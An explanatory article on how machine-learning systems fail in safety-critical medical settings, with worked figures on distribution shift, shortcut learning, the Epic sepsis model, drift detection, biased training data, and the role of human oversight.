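# Known weaknesses of AI in safety-critical settings, and what they mean for human monitoring

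## Background: how these systems learn and what a human monitor is for

Machine learning software gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Hospitals use it to read scans, and carmakers use it to keep vehicles in lane. A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can cause death, injury or serious damage. The usual safeguard is a person who watches the system, checks its output or takes over from it.

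Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, imagine an AI system that screens patients for heart conditions. It works well for months, until a malfunction makes it miss heart murmurs, the extra sounds of turbulent blood that can be a sign of a faulty valve. The system can fail this way without crashing, so the physician who uses it has to notice that patients with murmurs are going home with a clean result. Schlicker and colleagues, who went on to test 48 physicians in roughly this position, describe the physician's expected role as a "safety net" against malfunctions, whether they come from a technical fault, drifting data, bad input or a cyberattack. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct such failures, warns that a gradual decline may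 escape notice unless somebody monitors the system continuously.

### How a model learns from examples

To build a murmur detector, developers collect recordings of heart sounds, and experts label the murmur in each one as present, absent, or unclear. The model is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers to turn a recording into a score for each label. Training compares those scores with the experts' labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In this process, called supervised learning, nobody writes down what a murmur sounds like.

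A model can do well on its own training recordings by memorising them, so developers test it on recordings they kept back. Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, rebuilt two published murmur detectors and tried them on a public collection of 942 patients, 19% of whom had a murmur. They divided the patients into five groups for training and testing, keeping all of a patient's recordings in the same group. The developers of one of the original detectors had instead divided up fragments of recordings, which can put pieces from the same patient in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well because it has already been trained on that patient's recordings.

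The score on held-back test cases estimates the model's error rate on new cases from the training distribution, *P*, meaning the range and frequency of cases from which the data came. With enough test cases, this estimate is precise. For example, a detector that is right for 80% of 942 patients has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way. But if a clinic's patients, stethoscopes and background noise follow a different distribution, *Q*, the error rate that matters is the one on *Q*, and testing on more cases from *P* will not reveal it.

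Ladislaus and colleagues tested two heart-murmur detectors on recordings with artificial noise added. When white noise was nominally as strong as the heart sound, one detector labelled 21% of patients correctly and the other 81%. Even 81% is a modest result, since calling every patient murmur-free would be right 74% of the time. The detector that fell to 21% had the higher score on clean recordings, by the benchmark's official measure, so the clean score did not predict its failure in noise. Synthetic noise differs from the noise of a ward, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold in a real clinic.

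Using a test score therefore means assuming that future cases will resemble past ones. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a technical report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, call this assumption generally false but sometimes useful. They treat results on held-back data as an optimistic estimate because the data are finite and contain only past events, while the range of situations in the world is unlimited.

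### Why engineers cannot check it line by line

Conventional safety software starts from a specification. For example, an infusion pump's specification might require the motor to stop within one second if pressure in the line passes a set limit. An engineer can find the code that does this and verify it by working through each branch to show that it meets the requirement. If a test exposes a fault, a programmer corrects the faulty line of code. Kroll and Berzins distinguish verification from validation, which means checking whether the requirement itself is right.

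A murmur detector has no such document. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by a committee of US experts, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. An engineer can read the whole program and all its adjusted numbers without finding a definition of a murmur to check against a requirement. Developers also cannot patch a single failure the way a programmer fixes a line of code. The behaviour is statistical, as Kroll and Berzins point out, so developers have to judge it as a rate over many cases.

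Conventional safety arguments also hold only where the system runs in surroundings similar to those its designers considered, as the National Academies acknowledge, but engineers can often write those limits down. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a control system that guarantees a response within a maximum delay, provided that requests arrive no faster than a stated rate and the hardware works. Someone can monitor the rate of requests and raise an alarm when it goes too high. For the murmur detector, the matching condition is that heart sounds are like the ones in the collection, and the difficulty is in defining what counts as similar.

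### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a screening test, so clinicians split it up. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. Prevalence is the share of the whole group who have the condition. Schlicker and colleagues told their physicians that the AI had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 89%, which they based on published results for heart-sound AI. With a prevalence of 20%, close to the figure in the public collection, 1,000 patients divide up like this:

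| | Murmur | No murmur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 194 | 88 | 282 |
| AI clears the patient | 6 | 712 | 718 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 282 patients with a flag, 194 (69%) have a murmur. Of the 718 without a flag, six have a murmur, and a physician listening again to find them would go through about 120 recordings for each one. If the detector's sensitivity fell to 60% and nothing else changed, it would miss 80 murmurs instead of six. The physician would see 208 flags instead of 282, and each of those 208 would look the same as before.

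Low prevalence can make a detector's flags as unreliable as a fault would. If the same detector goes to a school clinic where 2% of the children have a murmur, it will flag about 127 children in every 1,000, and only about 19 of them will have one. Overall accuracy also depends on prevalence. The physicians also heard that the AI was 96% accurate, yet in the table it is right for 906 patients out of 1,000, or 91%. If all three advertised figures describe the same recordings, about seven in eight of those recordings were abnormal, a far higher share than in a screening clinic.

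### Four ways to fail

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases that a system meets in use. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. Data bias is a systematic flaw in what people sampled, measured or labelled, which the model learns as if it were fact. An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that training and testing covered poorly or not at all. Hallucination is plausible output from a generative model (one that produces text or images) that is false or unsupported by its source. For example, a summary may include a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the patient's record.

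Edge cases and distribution shift overlap, since an edge case is a single instance of distribution shift. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, a study of two programs that estimate from ultrasound how well the heart pumps, found that both tend to give normal-looking values when an image is atypical or noisy, whatever the true state of the heart. One such image is an edge case for the clinician reading it, and a clinic whose equipment or patients produce many of them has a distribution shift.

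Under-sampling produces both edge cases and errors that fall on particular groups. Training reduces the average error across the training data, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs there. Kroll and Berzins imagine a program that identifies aircraft parts, most of them from aeroplanes and a few from helicopters. If helicopters supply 2% of the parts, a program that gets every helicopter part wrong can still be 98% accurate. Whether people call this a biased data set or a string of edge cases depends mainly on whether the neglected cases share a name. Hallucination overlaps least with the other weaknesses, because a model can invent a finding even when it summarises an ordinary record.

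### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes this as the most common arrangement for radiology systems in use, with radiologists reviewing and editing AI output before it enters the official record and keeping responsibility for the final reading. A human on the loop watches the system act on its own and can intervene. A human over the loop sets the limits within which the system runs, reviews its results over weeks or months, and retrains or withdraws it, but does not handle individual cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide this work between developers, who track a model's drift across many cases, and compliance officers, who enforce regulations and contracts.

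Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the picture of a loop hides what matters, which is the person's causal role. The person is constitutive if the system can't produce a decision without them, and corrective if it can but they are able to intervene. The two roles can look almost alike on paper. For example, one system may act only once the operator approves, while another acts unless the operator vetoes it within a few seconds. If the operator leaves the room, the first system stops and the second continues as before.

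An approval gate can also be worthless if the person clicks "approve" without looking. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor a system and step in, in a way that substantially reduces its risks. They also count people who set limits beforehand or review logs afterwards as "on the loop". A separate word for these people is still useful because they cannot step in while the system is misreading a patient.

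One person may hold several of these positions at once. In an automated car that Baum and Laux describe, the driver must confirm each lane change and can overrule the car's choice of route. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may have adjusted its sensitivity in advance.

### The case for a human monitor

Safety engineers have good reason to want other safeguards around a learned component. The National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot meet that requirement alone. The comparison is rough, since benchmarks measure errors per picture and safety standards often measure dangerous failures per hour, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain. Extra sensors such as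 radar can make up part of the shortfall, and a human monitor can help in other ways.

The first of these is context. *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI* gives the example of a patient whom a model rates as low-risk but who has continuing chest pain, a changing ECG and low blood pressure. A clinician at the bedside can see all this and escalate care whatever the score. The clinician can also ask whether the model was built for this kind of patient, which is not part of the model's calculation. People can also cope with novelty. The National Academies report that a drone under machine-learned control beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but that human champions easily outflew such drones once the track had changed slightly. However, those pilots were flying drones themselves, not monitoring automated ones.

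People also make different mistakes from machines. Suppose that a physician listening alone would miss one murmur in five, which is far worse than the detector in the table. If the physician's misses are unrelated to the detector's, the physician will still catch about five of the six murmurs that the detector missed. In general, the chance that both miss a murmur is the detector's miss rate multiplied by the physician's miss rate *on the cases that the detector missed*, so the benefit depends on that second rate staying low. The physician will also raise some false alarms. Wrongly suspecting a murmur in a tenth of healthy patients would add about 71 to the 88 already in the table, which is acceptable where a missed murmur is much worse than an unnecessary ultrasound. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" for the best outcome, in which person and machine together do better than either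 alone.

A person with the authority to do so can also stop the process by discarding a result, sending the patient for another test, or switching the detector off and going back to stethoscopes until an engineer has found the fault. A person can be held accountable for what happened, too. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* observes that patients often want a physician's oversight before they will trust a system, and that responsibility may fall on the physician as final decision maker, though hospitals and developers can share the liability. This argument persuaded legislators in the European Union to require human oversight of high-risk systems by law.

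In the murmur case, the argument depends on five conditions. The physician must be able to detect the error, either from the heart sound itself or from some sign in the patient that conflicts with the output. There must be time to act between the output and the harm. The physician must be paying attention on the day of the malfunction, after months with nothing to find, and must be skilled enough at listening to hearts to trust his or her own ear over the machine's result. Finally, the physician must be free to override the system, which requires a working control and an employer who accepts the delay. Gaube and colleagues give particular weight to this last condition because, without it, people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

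## When the setting of use differs from the training data

The distribution *P* that supplied the training cases can differ in three ways from the distribution *Q* that a hospital actually meets. The three do different damage, and a person watching the system has a better chance of noticing some than others. To tell them apart, write *x* for what the system receives, such as an X-ray or a set of vital signs, and *y* for the fact it has to predict, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The frequency of each combination is

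P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

where P(y | x) is the chance of disease for a patient with a given input, and P(x | y) is the spread of inputs that sick patients, or healthy ones, produce.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the new images have higher contrast. The relationship between image and diagnosis is unchanged, and a radiologist would read the new images without trouble, but the model was trained on few or no images like them. The racing drones that lost to human champions on an altered track had a similar problem. Gravity and the motors were the same, but the layout was new. The drones were trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, and the National Academies attribute the defeat to a failure of this experience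 to carry over to the new layout. Researchers have seen similar results in car-racing games.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, when the murmur detector moves to a school clinic, far fewer children have murmurs, but recordings of children with and without murmurs sound the same as before. The overall mix of recordings also changes, as does the chance that a given recording comes from a child with a murmur.

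In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input makes different outcomes likely. Fever, fast breathing and low oxygen might have suggested bacterial pneumonia in 2019 and COVID-19 in April 2020. Changing the definition of a disease can also change P(y | x), even if the patients stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They found 5,832 cases under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third.

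Real shifts usually mix all three kinds. A pandemic, for example, changes who comes to hospital, how many of them have an infection, and what a fever is likely to indicate.

### The same detector with fewer sick patients

Label shift is the easiest to work out on paper. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 patients at each of two places:

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
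|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |
| Sick patients among those cleared | 20 of 740 | 2 of 884 |

As at the school clinic, the alarms become much less reliable although the model is unchanged. Its clearances become more reliable.

An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At 20% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69%. At 2%, they start at 1 to 49 and rise to 9 to 49, which is 16%. If the hospital knows both prevalences, it can correct scores that were accurate probabilities at the old site. It converts each score to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the new starting odds to the old, about 0.08. A score of 50% then becomes about 8%. The correction makes the percentages accurate again only if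 prevalence is all that changed, and it does not help the model separate sick patients from healthy ones.

### Learning the wrong cue

Some models' performance drops more at a new hospital than the difference in images would suggest, because the models relied on something unrelated to the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) traced how this happens using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems.

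At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a training set that pools the two, the hospital an image comes from is a strong clue to its label. The hospital is also easy to detect from the image. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. Training favours any cue that lowers the average error, so a pneumonia model will learn to use this one. Doing so raises its score on held-back test images from the same two hospitals, but doesn't help at another hospital, where the cue is absent or doesn't predict the label.

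The researchers measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The pooled model scored 0.931 on held-back images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Knowing which hospital an image came from can't help rank patients within that hospital, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the two sites apart. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets 0.861.

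Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the model did about as well at Indiana as on its internal test images. When the rates were 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the size of its effect, because Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia and the 0.815 score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. In two of the five comparisons between internal and external images, the researchers found no significant drop.

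Researchers made the same mistake in early work on COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of detector that several groups had published. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital, so any difference between the two sources, medical or not, predicted the label perfectly. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

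Concept shift could also have explained that loss, because papers tend to print striking cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained. Simpler models had the same gap. The researchers then took a positive and a negative image and swapped their laterality markers, the small letters that show the side of the body. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

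The usual remedy is to test the model at an outside hospital, but this work shows that outside data can contain some of the same misleading cues. In the Spanish data too, positive and negative images differed in things like how the patient was positioned. A model that uses such cues can pass the outside test without using information from the lungs.

### The Epic sepsis model

Unlike these X-ray models, which were research exercises, the Epic Sepsis Model was already in use at hundreds of US hospitals when outsiders first examined it closely. The model, made by the health-records software company Epic Systems, gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Early warning is valuable because mortality increases by 4% for each hour that treatment is delayed, according to a figure cited by Dutta and colleagues.

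Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the scores against the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that only 12% of alerts were true, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

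A large part of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Part of the gap probably also comes from a shortcut in the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a later Michigan study in which the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time using data from the whole stay, 62% using data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspected that some of the inputs encode the clinician's own suspicion. A model with that shortcut can score well in a retrospective test but be nearly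 useless on the ward, because it alerts clinicians to what they already suspect.

The original model's performance also varied between hospitals. In *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Epic rebuilt its sepsis model using the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. Version 2, released in 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 after local adjustment at four US health systems while version 1 ran silently in the background. They report that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 in August 2025, while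 more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and then ran it without showing anyone the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals without local adjustment.

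| Validation | Version | Stays or visits | AUC per stay | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, adjusted locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | 2, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not adjusted | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

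The studies set their alert thresholds differently, so the figures in the last column are only loosely comparable. Version 2 clearly ranks patients better than version 1, and Wong and colleagues found it ahead at every site and on every measure. But about three-quarters or more of its alerts are still false. The prevalence of sepsis explains much of this. At 60% sensitivity, version 2 had a specificity of 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet a larger share of Oregon's alerts were true (26% against 20%), because sepsis was over three times as common there.

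An alert threshold that suits one hospital can be wrong for another, too. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Michigan's figures also leave out the 30% of its sepsis patients who became septic within the first hour without a blood count, when the model can't give a reliable score.

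The AUC per stay also overstates how well a system works when it produces a new score every 15 minutes, because it uses only each patient's highest score, whereas a nurse has to handle alerts as they come. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In a simulation, muting them for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, apparently because an early false alert muted a later true one. Local training may help, since Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon, but the hospitals and scoring methods differ too much to attribute the whole difference to training.

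*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also had lower and more variable AUCs in outside validations than in the company's own reports.

### Drift, and how to detect it

Even if a hospital carefully validates a model when it goes live, the model can lose accuracy later as laboratories change their equipment, doctors change their habits and the population ages. This gradual shift is called drift. Hospitals can look for it in the model's inputs and outputs, which are available immediately, and in patient outcomes, which come later.

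Checking the inputs means comparing a recent window of data with a reference period. For a single quantity, such as the average heart rate or the share of patients with an alert, a control chart is enough. The analyst measures the normal week-to-week variation and raises an alarm when a new week falls more than three standard deviations from the usual value. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives weekly figures for Epic's original model. In the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients had an alert on a given day. The mean is 9.0% and the standard deviation is 0.43 percentage points, so the upper limit is 10.3%. The figure was 9.4% in the week of the first case, 10.6% the next week, which is over the limit, and 21% two weeks after that.

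The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses complained that there were too many. A chart of the pooled figures from 24 hospitals would have signalled a change at least a week sooner, though this is known only in hindsight and a single hospital's figures vary more. The chart also would not have identified the cause. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and a higher rate of alerts might have been entirely correct, but the study did not measure accuracy.

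Tests on the input distribution, P(x), cannot detect pure concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed. They can also react to a large change in the inputs that does no harm because the model still performs well.

Outcomes show whether a model still works, if enough of them arrive in time. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC each week for 24 weeks, with about 240 sepsis cases a week, and detected no drift. The two smallest hospitals in the group, both rural, together had about four cases a week. A four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, at the usual level of statistical significance, requires roughly 36 cases. The whole group would collect that many in about a day, and the two small hospitals in about two months. Pooling data across hospitals shortens the wait but can hide a fault that affects only one of them.

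Using the model can also distort the outcome data used to evaluate it. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it in their four-system study, a patient counts as infected only if a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and the patient is then recorded as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 arrived, which is some reassurance. Conversely, if prompt treatment prevents the organ damage, a good alert may be recorded as false. The hospital or vendor monitoring the model needs some cases whose labels don't depend on the alert, for example from periods when the model runs without showing alerts or from physicians who review charts without seeing the scores.

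### Would more training data solve it?

Training on data from more hospitals can help, but it does not automatically solve the problem. In the work of Zech and colleagues, models trained on a single hospital's data scored 0.725 and 0.756 at Indiana, and the pooled model scored 0.815, though the ranges of error overlap. Pooling raised the internal score even more, to 0.931, so the internal test became a more misleading guide to performance elsewhere. More sources help if the disease is about equally common in each of them, or if the developers correct for the imbalance. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used richer COVID-19 data sets than earlier work and still got high accuracy on sources the model had seen and poor accuracy on the rest.

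The modern version of the reply relies on foundation models, large networks that learn general features from very broad data before developers adapt them to a task. Zech's and DeGrave's networks were trained in a similar way on a smaller scale. Both first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, which DeGrave and colleagues expected to discourage reliance on quirks of the X-ray data. Both networks still learned shortcuts, because the labels in the final round of training correlated with the source of the X-rays. A foundation model adapted on similar data could learn shortcuts for the same reason. However, these networks were small by current standards, and photographs are a weak substitute for millions of medical scans in general training, so the experiments don't show how much better a large medical model would do.

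A larger training set does not solve two problems. First, it cannot include a disease that has not yet appeared, such as COVID-19 before 2020. Second, when a condition becomes rarer, a larger share of alarms are false for any detector that raises false alarms. If prevalence falls from 20% to 2% and sensitivity stays the same, the false alarm rate has to fall from 10% to 0.8% to keep 69% of alarms true. In version 2, Epic let each hospital fit the model to its own patients, which is a sensible response to differences between hospitals but does not protect against later changes in a hospital's patients.

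### What a person sees one case at a time

A radiologist can spot some covariate shift in a single image, such as a strange posture, a blurred film or an unfamiliar machine, but can't see whether the model depends on the feature that changed. For example, a radiologist treats the letter R in the corner as a label, and could not tell from the score that it had pushed the result towards COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues detected this effect by editing images and comparing the scores, which radiologists don't do when they read images. The model's own confidence isn't a dependable guide either, because the model learned that from the training data too.

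With label shift, an alarm looks the same whether 69% or 16% of alarms are true. But a physician who learns whether each alarm was true, and keeps count, can notice the difference quickly. If 69% were true, two or fewer true alarms in a run of ten would occur about once in 500 times, while at 16% that is the normal result. An emergency doctor whose patients move on to other wards may never get this feedback.

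Missed cases are much harder for staff to notice. In the Michigan data, 31,484 hospital stays had no sepsis alert, and 5.4% of those patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients. Patients without an alert were therefore only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall. But about 17 in 18 of them did not have it, so a nurse caring for them could easily have concluded that the model worked.

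The Michigan nurses who complained in April 2020 had noticed the number of alerts, which they could see only across many patients, and their complaints were enough to get the alerts paused. To find out whether the alerts had also become less accurate, someone would have had to check the records to see which patients really had sepsis.

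## Biased data and errors concentrated in subgroups

A hospital that checks its records can still miss a serious fault if it calculates only one accuracy figure for all its patients. Suppose a model is right for 97% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and for 77% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%, which looks good. But among 1,000 patients, it makes 27 errors in the group of 900 and 23 in the group of 100, so a patient in the smaller group is nearly eight times as likely to get a wrong result.

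Splitting the results by group reveals the gap if the test set is large enough and the records show each patient's group. With 100 patients, the 77% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and with ten it would be about 26.

Biased data can cause a gap like this in several ways. Developers may sample too few people from a group, an instrument may measure that group less accurately, or the label that stands in for the true outcome may be wrong more often for that group. Collecting more data of the same kind can fix a shortage of examples, but it repeats faulty measurements or labels.

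### Who is in the data

As with the helicopter parts, training gives little weight to a small group. If a disease looks different in that group, the model may never learn the difference.

The best-known evidence of unequal errors in medical imaging comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of classifier on each of three large public collections and on all three combined, which contained 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They counted how often the models gave the label "no finding", meaning no disease detected, to patients who were ill according to their records. They chose this error because a triage system would send such patients to the back of the queue, whereas a patient with the wrong diagnosis would at least see a doctor.

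The models' AUCs, averaged over all labels, were between 0.81 and 0.86. But in the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, the models missed disease more often in women, in patients under 20, in Black and Hispanic patients, and in patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They often missed disease at even higher rates in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, they missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

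Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more missed disease had fewer false diagnoses. The model was therefore biased towards calling these patients healthy, since a model that was only less accurate for them would have made more errors of both kinds.

Under-sampling could explain part of this. Only 2% of the Boston images came from patients under 20, 6% from Hispanic patients and 9% from patients on Medicaid. But 48% of the images came from women, and the models still missed more disease in women than in men, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole cause.

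The labels may be another cause. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. The reports may also reflect doctors' tendency to under-diagnose the same patients. Differences in prevalence probably contribute too. Young patients are less often ill, so a model that has learned this will give them lower scores. A single threshold for everyone will then miss more of the young patients who are ill, while raising fewer false alarms among those who are not.

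The pattern did not hold in the collection from the National Institutes of Health, which admits patients for research. There, the models missed the most disease in men and in people over 80, although the figure for the over-80s is based on only 37 images.

### How the input was measured

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries from how much red and infrared light the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment probably changes the relationship between this absorption and blood oxygen, as *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, explains.

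In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared 10,789 oximeter readings with direct measurements from arterial blood. They studied 1,609 patients receiving oxygen at Michigan's own hospital (276 of them Black) and 8,392 intensive-care patients at 178 US hospitals (1,050 of them Black), according to Healio's *Pulse oximeter readings more likely to be inaccurate* (2020). When oximeters at Michigan read 92% to 96%, which would reassure many clinicians, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In the larger group, the corresponding figures were 17% and 6%, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020).

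A model that takes oximeter readings as input inherits their error, even if the oximeter itself uses no machine learning. If a patient's true oxygen level is 87% and the model receives 94%, it can't detect the error from that number alone. Training on more Black patients won't help if their records contain the same inflated readings. To learn to correct the readings, a model would need information related to skin tone, as well as outcomes or blood tests to compare them with.

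How much harm the error does is less certain. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concluded that hidden low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients than in white patients. It could not draw firm conclusions about the clinical consequences, because there were few studies and they defined outcomes differently. Still, patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently had worse outcomes than those without it.

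The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has responded slowly. In 2013 it recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias* reports that only 25% of summaries for devices cleared since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. The agency first warned about the accuracy problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive.

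The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a non-binding draft. In its announcement, the FDA asked manufacturers to test more people and to assess their skin tone both by eye, against a standard colour scale, and by an objective calculation. Manufacturers that demonstrate comparable accuracy could state this prominently on the label. The guidance was still not final in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) listed it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming year.

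### What stood in for the true outcome

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial ranking algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their primary care physician, who considered whether they would benefit.

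At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

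The program did not use race as an input. The bias came from its label. The developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and they treated this cost as a measure of need. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a lecture for economics students, reproduces the researchers' comparison of cost and need. The program predicted costs about equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty in travelling to appointments, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a more accurate prediction of cost would not have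 removed the bias.

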